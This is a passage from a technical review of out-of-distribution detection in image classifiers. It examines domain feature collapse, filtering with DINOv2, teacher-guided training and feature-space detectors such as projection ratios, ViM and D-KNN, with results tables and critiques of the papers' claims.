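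The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. Each figure is a false-positive rate, the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The averages leave out a dataset of rock photographs, for which the results were different. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on a wide variety of images, and ReAct is a detection method that truncates large activations before computing the category scores.

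| Detection method | Colon: held-out tissue types | Colon: other domains | Ten datasets: held-out categories | Ten datasets: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 59.1 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| ReAct | 39.0 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 40.0 | 13.2 | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8 | 12.5 | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance in frozen DINOv2 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
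| DINOv2 filter, then nearest-neighbour distance | 41.5 | 0.2 | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 filter, then ReAct | 40.6 | 0.7 | 72.3 | 4.1 |

The colon network's false-positive rate on MNIST digits is 38.2%, which is surprisingly high for telling digits from tissue. The paper's abstract gives the MNIST rate as 53%, but that is the network's average over all eight other domains.

However, the table is also evidence against a complete collapse. Switching from the softmax probability to the nearest-neighbour distance lowers the colon network's false-positive rate from 53.0% to 13.2%. The network and images are the same, so the network's features must contain domain information that its softmax probabilities make little use of. This fits the third sense of loss better than the first.

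The comparison between frozen and retrained versions of DINOv2 is the best evidence that training on one domain does some damage. With the nearest-neighbour distance, the average false-positive rate for other domains rose from 0.9% before retraining to 25.4% afterward. Detection of held-out categories improved, with the false-positive rate falling from 79.7% to 61.9%. Both versions had the same architecture, starting weights and score, so retraining must have changed the features in a way that made other domains harder to detect.

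This still does not show that the single domain was responsible. Retraining on a few categories from several domains might do similar damage, and the paper does not test this. The number of categories is a particular concern because Harun and colleagues found that it strongly affects how much readable information about unfamiliar categories survives. A fair test would vary only the number of domains while keeping the number of categories and images the same.

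### Filtering with another network

The proposed remedy, domain filtering, uses frozen DINOv2 features to reject images from other domains. It measures how far each image lies from its 50 nearest training images and rejects the image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier.

This works very well for most of the datasets. On the colon data, adding the filter to ReAct cut the false positive rate for other domains from 61.2% to 0.7%, with little effect on held-out tissue types. It worked less well on the rock photographs, where the false positive rate was still 52.5% when the filter was combined with the nearest-neighbour distance. Unusual training images, such as a marble countertop, had raised the threshold. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the rate to 27.9%.

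DINOv2 separates the domains almost perfectly on its own, so the filter would fix a failing detector whatever caused the failure. The filter also leaves the classifier's features unchanged. Its success is useful in practice, and Yang and colleagues take it as strong evidence for their theory of domain feature collapse, but it fits at least as well with the objection that a classifier is the wrong tool for detection.

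### Collapse onto the class directions

In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) replace the claim of zero information with a measurable claim about geometry. In what they call domain-sensitivity collapse, training concentrates the features in the few directions that separate the categories and suppresses the others, including those that would reveal a change of domain.

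A simple linear model shows how weight decay could cause this. Each input is $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the two categories, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. If the variation along $a$ is uncorrelated with the variation perpendicular to it, weights perpendicular to $a$ increase the penalty without helping classification, so the best weights lie along $a$. A change of domain perpendicular to $a$ then has no effect on the features. If the two were correlated, the perpendicular directions could help cancel noise, and the best weights could include them.

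To measure the collapse, Yang and colleagues split the covariance of the features into variation between category means and variation within categories. The means of $C$ categories can differ along at most $C-1$ directions, so if almost no variation remains within categories, the effective rank should be close to $C$. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy measure that Huh and colleagues used, computed from the variances. It equals the number of directions when the variance is spread evenly among them.

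In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training categories, even though the ResNet-50 had 2,048 features. The exceptions were the datasets of rock and waste photographs, whose categories are visually varied. These low ranks are direct evidence that the features of familiar images are low-dimensional.

The theorem about unfamiliar images is less convincing. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar features match to within $\varepsilon$ in the class directions, and that their average squared length outside those directions is at most $\tau^2$. The theorem says that the average difference between their nearest-neighbour distances, after matching the two sets of scores as closely as possible, is at most about

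$$\varepsilon + 4\tau^2.$$

This is wrong when $\tau$ is small, because the proof bounds squared distances and then applies the bound to the distances themselves. Suppose all the familiar features of each category coincide at one point, and each unfamiliar feature lies 0.1 from such a point in a suppressed direction. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.04, but the distances differ by 0.1. Even a corrected bound would not show that detection fails. In this example, every unfamiliar distance is larger than every familiar one, so the AUROC is 1.

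The measurements also suggest that some signal remains outside the class directions. Unfamiliar features had more squared length there than familiar ones in 38 of 40 dataset splits. A detector could use that difference even if both amounts were small. The Mahalanobis distance can do this unless its covariance matrix is regularised too strongly.

### Training with a teacher

Yang and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by adding a second goal to training. A frozen DINOv2 network serves as the teacher, and the classifier is the student. For each training image $x$, the method takes the teacher's features $u(x)$ and subtracts their overall mean $\mu$. It also removes the directions that separate the teacher's category means. If $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto those directions, what remains is

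$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I-P_{\text{cls}})(u(x)-\mu),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small extra network $h$ tries to predict this remainder from the student's features $z$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(h(z),u_{\text{dom}}(x)\right)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments. To predict the remainder, the student has to keep some detail that the labels do not require. The teacher and $h$ are used only during training, so the classifier needs no extra compute to run.

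The next table compares ordinary and teacher-guided training for the ResNet-50. The last two columns give false-positive rates, in per cent, for images from other domains.

| Dataset | Training categories | Effective rank | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 0.7 | 13.3 → 2.3 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 → 9.9 | 3.7 → 0.9 | 31.5 → 17.9 |
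| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 → 15.9 | 13.7 → 1.8 | 31.4 → 4.7 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 → 18.0 | 6.3 → 2.7 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.2 → 35.2 | 62.8 → 50.5 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 → 47.0 | 30.2 → 31.7 | 33.9 → 28.3 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 → 64.9 | 14.5 → 17.9 | 31.8 → 29.2 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 → 389.3 | 46.5 → 33.9 | 60.4 → 40.4 |

On average, the nearest-neighbour rate fell from 35.0% to 22.7%. The paper's main results show the Mahalanobis distance rate falling from 25.6% to 13.9%, but its results for the individual datasets average to a smaller fall, from 22.5% to 15.6%. The other detection methods also improved on average. Held-out categories remained hard to detect, with the nearest-neighbour rate falling only from 70.3% to 68.4%.

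Effective rank predicts these results poorly. Before the teacher was added, kidney tissue had one of the lowest ranks and the best Mahalanobis result, while the rock photographs had by far the highest rank and one of the worst results. The rock network had only 1,245 training images, too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which may partly explain its poor result.

Changes in rank do not predict the improvement well either. For yoga poses, the rank rose tenfold and the Mahalanobis result got slightly worse, although results for that dataset varied widely between splits. The paper says the reduction in false positives grows in proportion to the gain in rank, but its graph of this relationship leaves out food, yoga and waste.

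### What did the teacher change?

The teacher-guided training experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between rank and detection across trained networks, because the researchers changed the training objective while keeping the images and architecture the same. Detection improved on average, so training on one domain does not inevitably lead to poor detection. The experiment does not identify which effect of the new objective caused the improvement.

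Besides preventing the student from discarding information, the teacher passes on what DINOv2 learned from a far more varied set of images, which seems to have improved the classifier generally. Accuracy on familiar categories rose from 66.5% to 74.2% for rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% for food, though it fell from 84.8% to 80.7% for yoga poses. Better features of any kind might have helped detection.

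The term "domain" is also misleading here, because the training target leaves out whatever all the training images have in common. If every slide has the same purple stain, the teacher's response to the stain is part of the mean $\mu$, which the method subtracts. The remainder is mostly variation within categories. Learning to preserve that variation may make a network more sensitive to other domains, but it is different from learning to recognise the training domain.

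The results for a DINOv2 student fit this interpretation. The frozen teacher alone had a Mahalanobis false-positive rate of 1.1% for other domains. A student that started from the same weights reached 22.3% after ordinary retraining and 21.5% with the teacher's guidance. If the extra loss term preserved the information that let the original network detect other domains so well, it should have prevented much more of this increase. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher was too similar to the student to add anything new. That would explain why the student learned little from the teacher, but not why it lost so much of the detection ability it started with.

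The classifier also may not use the extra detail in the features. On the clothing data, teacher guidance lowered the Mahalanobis rate but raised the rate for the energy score, which depends on the category scores, from 15.8% to 53.7%. The energy results varied by about 30 percentage points between splits, so the size of the change is uncertain. Strengthening the teacher signal did not consistently improve the results either. On the satellite images, the energy score gave rates of 21.3%, 10.3%, 23.1% and 19.8% at $\lambda$ values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

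A useful control would be to give the student the same teacher targets but shuffle them between images. If detection still improved, the detail in the targets about each image could not be the cause. Another control would be to spread the features over more directions without a teacher. Linear probes for the domain, trained before and after each change, would show whether more information about the domain had become readable.

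### Infrared and stained tissue

Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, changed the training images while keeping the tissue the same. They photographed prostate sections with an infrared microscope in ten wavelength bands, then stained the same sections with the dyes pathologists normally use and photographed them in colour. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of image to detect tumours, splitting the patients into training and test groups in 15 ways.

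The infrared images contain more chemical detail, but the network trained on them was less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 83.9% for stained tissue. When the researchers used another network to convert the infrared images into artificial stained ones, a classifier trained on the results reached 83.2%. The conversion could not add information about the tissue that its infrared image lacked, so missing information does not seem to be the main reason for the lower accuracy.

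Oh and colleagues also estimated the effective dimension of the last-layer features in three ways. Two of the estimates were lower for infrared than for stained tissue (19.9 against 31.4, and 43.8 against 63.3), and the third was nearly the same for both (17.1 against 17.7). Reducing the ten infrared bands to three did not raise accuracy, so the number of input channels does not explain the difference.

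The infrared network made little use of the spatial structure of the tissue. Replacing each image with its average spectrum and retraining lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for the stained-tissue network. Oh and colleagues suggest that the infrared network can fit most of the training examples from the spectra alone, and that training therefore does little to teach it more complex patterns.

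These results show that a network can neglect information that would help it choose the right label, though they concern familiar inputs and do not show what happens to images from another domain. A single-domain classifier's features may therefore lack a cue that is relevant to the label, because training had already found an easier one. The neglect may also affect the quality of a network's uncertainty estimates. When Oh and colleagues rejected the images that the networks were least certain about, the remaining predictions were less well calibrated for infrared images than for stained tissue, with all eleven uncertainty measures they tried.

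## Detection methods as tests of where the signal lies

A detector that uses only some directions of the features tests whether familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ along those directions. Such a difference can affect the label if the next weight matrix preserves the directions, but the classifier makes little or no use of it if the matrix suppresses them. Researchers have built detectors that use preserved directions and others that use suppressed ones, mostly to improve benchmark scores. The results are also evidence about the second step of the account, in which OOD features lie largely in the weak directions of the weights.

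### The projection detector

Uematsu and colleagues used their account to build a detector that measures alignment in a layer with weight matrix $W$ and incoming features $x$.

1. Decompose the matrix as $W = USV^\top$.
2. Drop every singular direction whose singular value is less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest, typically 0.01.
3. Collect the remaining directions as the columns of a matrix $V_\varepsilon$.
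4. Compute the ratio of projected to full length,
$$r(x) = \frac{\|V_\varepsilon^\top x\|}{\|x\|}.$$
5. Flag the input as OOD if the ratio is low.

The paper's main text reverses the last step, but its appendix gives it correctly.

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the third multiplier is 0.005 times the largest, so the detector drops the third axis. The ratio then equals the alignment, which is 1.0 for the familiar input and 0.08 for the unfamiliar ones.

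NuSA, the null-space method of Cook and colleagues, uses the same ratio but keeps every direction with a non-zero singular value. In the example, it would keep all three axes, so every input would have a ratio of 1 and the detector would be useless. This weakness can matter in real networks because singular values in a trained matrix are rarely exactly zero unless the matrix has more inputs than outputs.

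The table gives the median AUROC at the penultimate fully connected layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | VGG-13: CIFAR-100 | VGG-13: SVHN | VGG-13: MNIST | ResNet-18: CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18: SVHN | ResNet-18: MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.886 | 0.944 | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.919 | 0.958 | 0.956 |
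| NuSA | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Projection detector | 0.901 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.924 | 0.969 | 0.982 |

NuSA's results also varied far more between training runs than the projection detector's. For MNIST in VGG-13, the quartiles lay about 0.16 from the median for NuSA and 0.004 for the projection detector. The exact cut-off seems to matter little. When Uematsu and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 barely changed at most layers until they removed most of the parameters.

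The projection detector uses only the weights, so it needs no training images once the network is trained. The ratio does not depend on the length of the whole feature vector, unlike the projected length used for the earlier depth curves. The table is therefore good evidence that OOD features are less aligned with the weights than ID features are.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratios, so it does not measure how much less aligned unfamiliar features are with the strong directions. If familiar ratios averaged 0.95 and unfamiliar ones 0.93, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the AUROC would be 0.92, about what the detector achieves for CIFAR-100. Yet 86% of the squared length of a typical unfamiliar vector would still lie in the strong directions. The paper does not report typical ratios, so its results support the claim that OOD features are less aligned,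 but not the stronger claim that they lie largely in the weak directions.

### Two kinds of weak direction

A direction can be weak because the next weight matrix maps it nearly to zero, or because the training features hardly vary along it. The projection detector and NuSA use the first sense. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the second, since it measures deviations relative to the spread of the training features. According to Uematsu and colleagues, Kamoi and Kobayashi showed in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) that much of the distance's success comes from these low-variance directions.

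Wang, Li and colleagues use the second definition in *ViM* (2022). Their method measures the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. It scales this length and uses it as the score of an extra "virtual" category. An input counts as OOD if the virtual category outweighs the real ones.

If training lines up the features with the weights, the two definitions should pick out much the same directions. Zöngür and colleagues found a clear exception in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It is the direction

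$$p = W^\dagger \mathbf{1},$$

where $W^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Moving the features along $p$ raises all the category scores equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

$p$ is very weak in the weights, and lies almost exactly along the singular direction with the smallest non-zero singular value. This is because the gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the category scores always sum to zero, so they never strengthen the part of $W$ that raises all the scores together, while weight decay keeps shrinking it. However, $p$ is strong in the features, where it overlaps with many of the directions along which the training features vary most, especially the strongest. Uematsu and colleagues set a scope for their account that excludes a ResNet-50 with a thousand categories, but the same argument about gradients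 applies to a softmax classifier with ten.

### What the last layer ignores

Zöngür and colleagues split each feature vector into a decisive part, which lies in the first $k$ singular directions of the last weight matrix, and an insignificant part, which lies in the rest. They chose $k$ so that the two parts had about the same average length for training images.

They scored the insignificant part of a new image by comparing it with the insignificant parts of a random tenth of the training images and averaging the cosine similarity to the closest matches. They scored the decisive part with SCALE, which rescales an image's features before computing the energy score. The table shows the AUROC for ResNet-50, averaged over two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets.

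| Score | Part of the features | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | All | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Cosine similarity | Decisive part | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Cosine similarity | Insignificant part | 0.675 | 0.927 |
| Cosine similarity | Null space of the weights only | 0.664 | 0.922 |
| Cosine similarity | Low-variance directions | 0.641 | 0.716 |
| Cosine similarity | Low-variance directions and $p$ | 0.657 | 0.906 |
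| SCALE | All | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| SCALE | Decisive part | 0.849 | 0.936 |

For far-OOD images, the cosine score works best on the insignificant part. It works almost as well on the null space alone, which cannot affect the category scores. The penultimate features therefore contain information that distinguishes these images from familiar ones, but the last layer does not use it, which is the third sense of loss.

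The low-variance directions alone do much worse, with a far-OOD AUROC of 0.716. Adding the single direction $p$ raises it to 0.906. A detector limited to directions where the features of familiar inputs hardly vary can therefore miss a signal in a high-variance direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

The pattern reverses for near-OOD images. The cosine score is lower on the insignificant part than on the decisive part or the whole feature vector. Restricting SCALE to the decisive part raises its near-OOD result from 0.814 to 0.849 but lowers its far-OOD result. An unfamiliar animal probably differs from familiar ones mainly in the features the network uses to tell animals apart, whereas a surface texture can differ in many other ways.

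The earlier layers produce the decisive and insignificant parts with the same weights, so training to improve the decisive part also changes the insignificant part. Zöngür and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they suggest that the insignificant part resembles the features of a random network because training does not affect directions along which the loss is constant. Applying the cosine score to an untrained ResNet-50 would test how much of the signal random features can supply.

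The pattern also depends on the architecture. In MobileNetV2, another ImageNet classifier, the score on the insignificant part had an AUROC of 0.964 for textures, but only 0.648 to 0.731 for a set of plant and animal photographs and two sets of scenes. The ordinary energy score reached 0.812 to 0.889 on those three sets. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features for its 1,000 categories, so the shape of its last matrix guarantees only 280 null directions, compared with 1,048 in ResNet-50. It may therefore have fewer directions that can carry a signal the classifier ignores.

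### Removing the strongest component

Before a convolutional network averages its features over spatial positions, a picture's features form a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. *RankFeat* (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022) subtracts the component with the largest singular value from this matrix and scores what remains. The method relies on this component being more dominant in OOD pictures than in familiar ones.

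Uematsu and colleagues attribute the dominance of one component to information loss. They argue that once only dataset bias remains, the features contain so little information that they concentrate in that component.

But the matrix would also have rank one if every position had the same mix of channels at different strengths. A close-up of striped cloth could produce such features even in a network that preserved every detail of the stripes. A component that dominates one picture's features also may not be shared by other pictures, as it would be if it were dataset bias.

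The effect also does not appear in every network. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Zöngür and colleagues, RankFeat had an AUROC of 0.510 for near-OOD images and 0.539 for far-OOD images, barely better than guessing.

### Scoring the strong and weak directions separately

Strong directions can hide a signal in weak ones, even from a detector that has access to every direction. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for detectors that measure the distance to the nearest training features.

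Suppose that familiar inputs typically lie 0.30 from their neighbours along the high-variance directions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.02 away along the remaining directions, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An unfamiliar input at distances of 0.30 and 0.06 has a total distance of 0.306, compared with 0.301 for a typical familiar input. This difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a detector that uses total distance would miss the input. But its distance along the remaining directions, measured separately, is eight standard deviations above normal.

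The proposed detector, D-KNN, makes use of this. It splits the features into a principal part, which contains the main directions of variation in the training data, and a residual part. It finds the nearest-neighbour distance $s_v$ in each part, subtracts the average $\mu_v$ for familiar data and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_v$:

$$\tilde{s}_v = \frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

The final score is the average of the two results, so D-KNN resembles a coarse Mahalanobis distance with one scale for all the principal directions and another for all the residual ones.

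In a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN cut the false-positive rate for MNIST from 31.3% to 2.3%. This rate is the share of OOD images that are classed as familiar when 95% of familiar images are classed correctly. Averaged over seven datasets, the rate fell from 36.8% to 26.7%.

The energy score, however, detected the digits with a false-positive rate of only 0.01%. A clear difference between digits and familiar photographs had therefore reached the category scores, but the original nearest-neighbour distance had failed to use it. A poor detector can make a network appear to have lost a signal that is still present.

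The benefit was also uneven. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the false-positive rate for MNIST rose from 1.6% to 5.5%. On ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average rate from 57.1% to 54.6% but raised the rate for one of the hardest datasets, ImageNet-O, from 64.9% to 74.5%.

Peng and colleagues also prove that D-KNN's errors vanish as familiar features collapse onto their category means. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs stay at least a fixed distance further away than familiar ones while the spread of the familiar inputs shrinks to zero. If the network shrinks this extra distance and the spread by the same factor, dividing by the spread gives no advantage. The proof therefore assumes that the network does not suppress the signal, which is the question disputed in the debate over information loss.

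Uematsu and colleagues suggested that a much deeper and wider network might compress a hundred categories enough to make OOD detection reliable. In the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the features were strongly compressed, with 490 times as much variance in the principal directions as in the residual ones, but this was not enough to make two detectors reliable. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.434 for MNIST to 0.917 for a set of scenes. ViM averaged 0.676, down from 0.965 when the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio of 490 depends on how many directions count as principal, and it describes the features rather than the weights, so the prediction could still hold for low-rank weights.

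### When familiar and unfamiliar features overlap

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce the same features, a detector can't separate them by using different directions in feature space. Li and colleagues argue that this makes feature-based detection unsound as a whole. Such a detector tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, not whether the input comes from another source.

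In the network that Uematsu and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, at least in the two main directions of variation. This overlap is awkward for their account as well as for detectors. Dogs whose features resemble those of cats should align with the next weight matrix about as well as cats do, so shrinkage in the weak directions does not explain why the network fails to distinguish the two. Information about unfamiliar inputs can therefore be missing even when their alignment is high.

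To estimate how much ID and OOD features overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell them apart, using examples of both. They treat its performance on new images as the best any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult near-OOD dataset was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

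This shortfall, which they call irreducible, limits only linear detectors. If familiar features formed a ring and unfamiliar ones lay at its centre, no linear classifier could separate them, but a detector that measured distance from the centre could separate them perfectly.

Features can also contain a signal that is hard to locate. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation from ID and OOD features together, then kept the number of directions that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average in four ImageNet networks.

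In a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that most improved detection on one near-OOD dataset made it worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. ViM, which uses only ID data to select its directions, gave little or no improvement over the Mahalanobis distance in the vision transformers. Unfamiliar inputs may not all differ from familiar ones in the same directions.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, accept that no detector can be best for every source of OOD data. They propose the narrower task of identifying inputs outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region where training inputs can occur. They prove that a projection can sometimes identify such inputs with certainty.

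Let $h(x)$ be the features of an input and let $\mathcal{P}$ project onto all the directions that features of training inputs can occupy. If $h$ is continuous at $x$ and

$$\|\mathcal{P}h(x)\| < \|h(x)\|,$$

then $x$ lies outside the support. The reason is that if $x$ were inside it, nearby training inputs would have nearly the same features, and so they too would extend beyond the directions that training features can occupy.

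In practice, the directions have to be estimated from data. Suppose training features occupy $C$ directions, the weakest with strength $\lambda_C$ (an eigenvalue of the average of $hh^\top$), and the estimate of that matrix is off by at most $\epsilon$. The result then holds if the squared ratio of projected to full length is below

$$1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C-\epsilon}.$$

The threshold falls from 0.78 when the error is a tenth of $\lambda_C$ to zero when the error is a third of $\lambda_C$, at which point the guarantee is empty.

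The theorem can show that an input is OOD, but not that it is familiar. A dog whose features overlap with those of cats has a ratio of 1, so the theorem gives no reason to reject the dog. The theorem also concerns the directions of the training features, whereas the detector of Uematsu and colleagues uses the strong directions of the weights. Familiar inputs in ResNet-50 vary greatly along $p$, which the weights nearly remove, so a low ratio in that detector does not prove that an input is OOD.

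### Rankings depend on the network

The most extensive comparison here is by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested about twenty kinds of score on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training sets had 10 to 200 categories. They evaluated the scores by how many failures get through as a system accepts more inputs, rather than by AUROC, and grouped methods whose rankings did not differ significantly.

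The best group of methods depended on the network and the type of shift. In VGG-13, methods that use the category scores, such as energy, did well on near-OOD images. Methods that use the geometry of the features, such as the angle to the category means or the distance to a decision boundary, did best on larger shifts. In the vision transformer, the most consistent methods were one based on gradients and one that applies a non-linear transformation to the features, then measures the error in reconstructing a new input from the main directions of the training features. ViM was often among the best in the transformer for near and far shifts, but not for those in between.

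Removing low-variance directions before scoring improved several methods in both networks. Those directions must have added more noise than signal for these methods, although ViM relies on signal in them.

Whether a dataset counts as "near" or "far" depends on how distance is measured. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped datasets by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN fell in a middle group and photographs of scenes in the far group, although the OpenOOD benchmark counts both as far.

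They conclude that the learned features matter more than the choice of score. The two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not show which property of the features is responsible. Seleznova and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining by comparing networks with similar architectures and accuracy. Methods that model the region occupied by familiar features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, tended to do best in networks pretrained on large general datasets. Methods that measure unusual behaviour, such as low confidence, were more competitive in networks trained only on the task.

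The larger comparison did not include NuSA, RankFeat or the projection detector. The projection detector's good results therefore come from the four small convolutional designs of Uematsu and colleagues, and mostly from networks with ten categories. It is unknown whether the detector would do as well in a pretrained transformer.

### The same score for different kinds of loss

If the third multiplier of the example layer were 0 instead of 0.05, the layer would destroy the third coordinate, but the projection detector would still give the same ratios. So even perfect detection cannot show whether a layer shrinks OOD detail or destroys it.

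The detector also computes its ratio from the features entering the layer, before the layer has suppressed any detail. A low ratio predicts that the layer will suppress much of the input, but it does not measure what remains afterward. Later layers might still amplify the remainder.

If a detector succeeds, the features it uses must contain some information about whether an input is familiar, but this is at most one bit per input when half the inputs are OOD. Successful detection doesn't show whether the network also kept other information, such as a digit's shape.

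To find out which, researchers could combine the projection with the decoding experiments described earlier. They could split the OOD features entering a layer into their strong and weak parts and train a separate probe on each to recognise the digits. If only the weak part revealed the digit, a third probe could test whether the digit was still decodable from the layer's output. The split used by Zöngür and colleagues would allow a simpler test at the last layer. If a probe could decode the digit from the null space but not from the rest of the features, the network would have kept the information where it could not affect the label.
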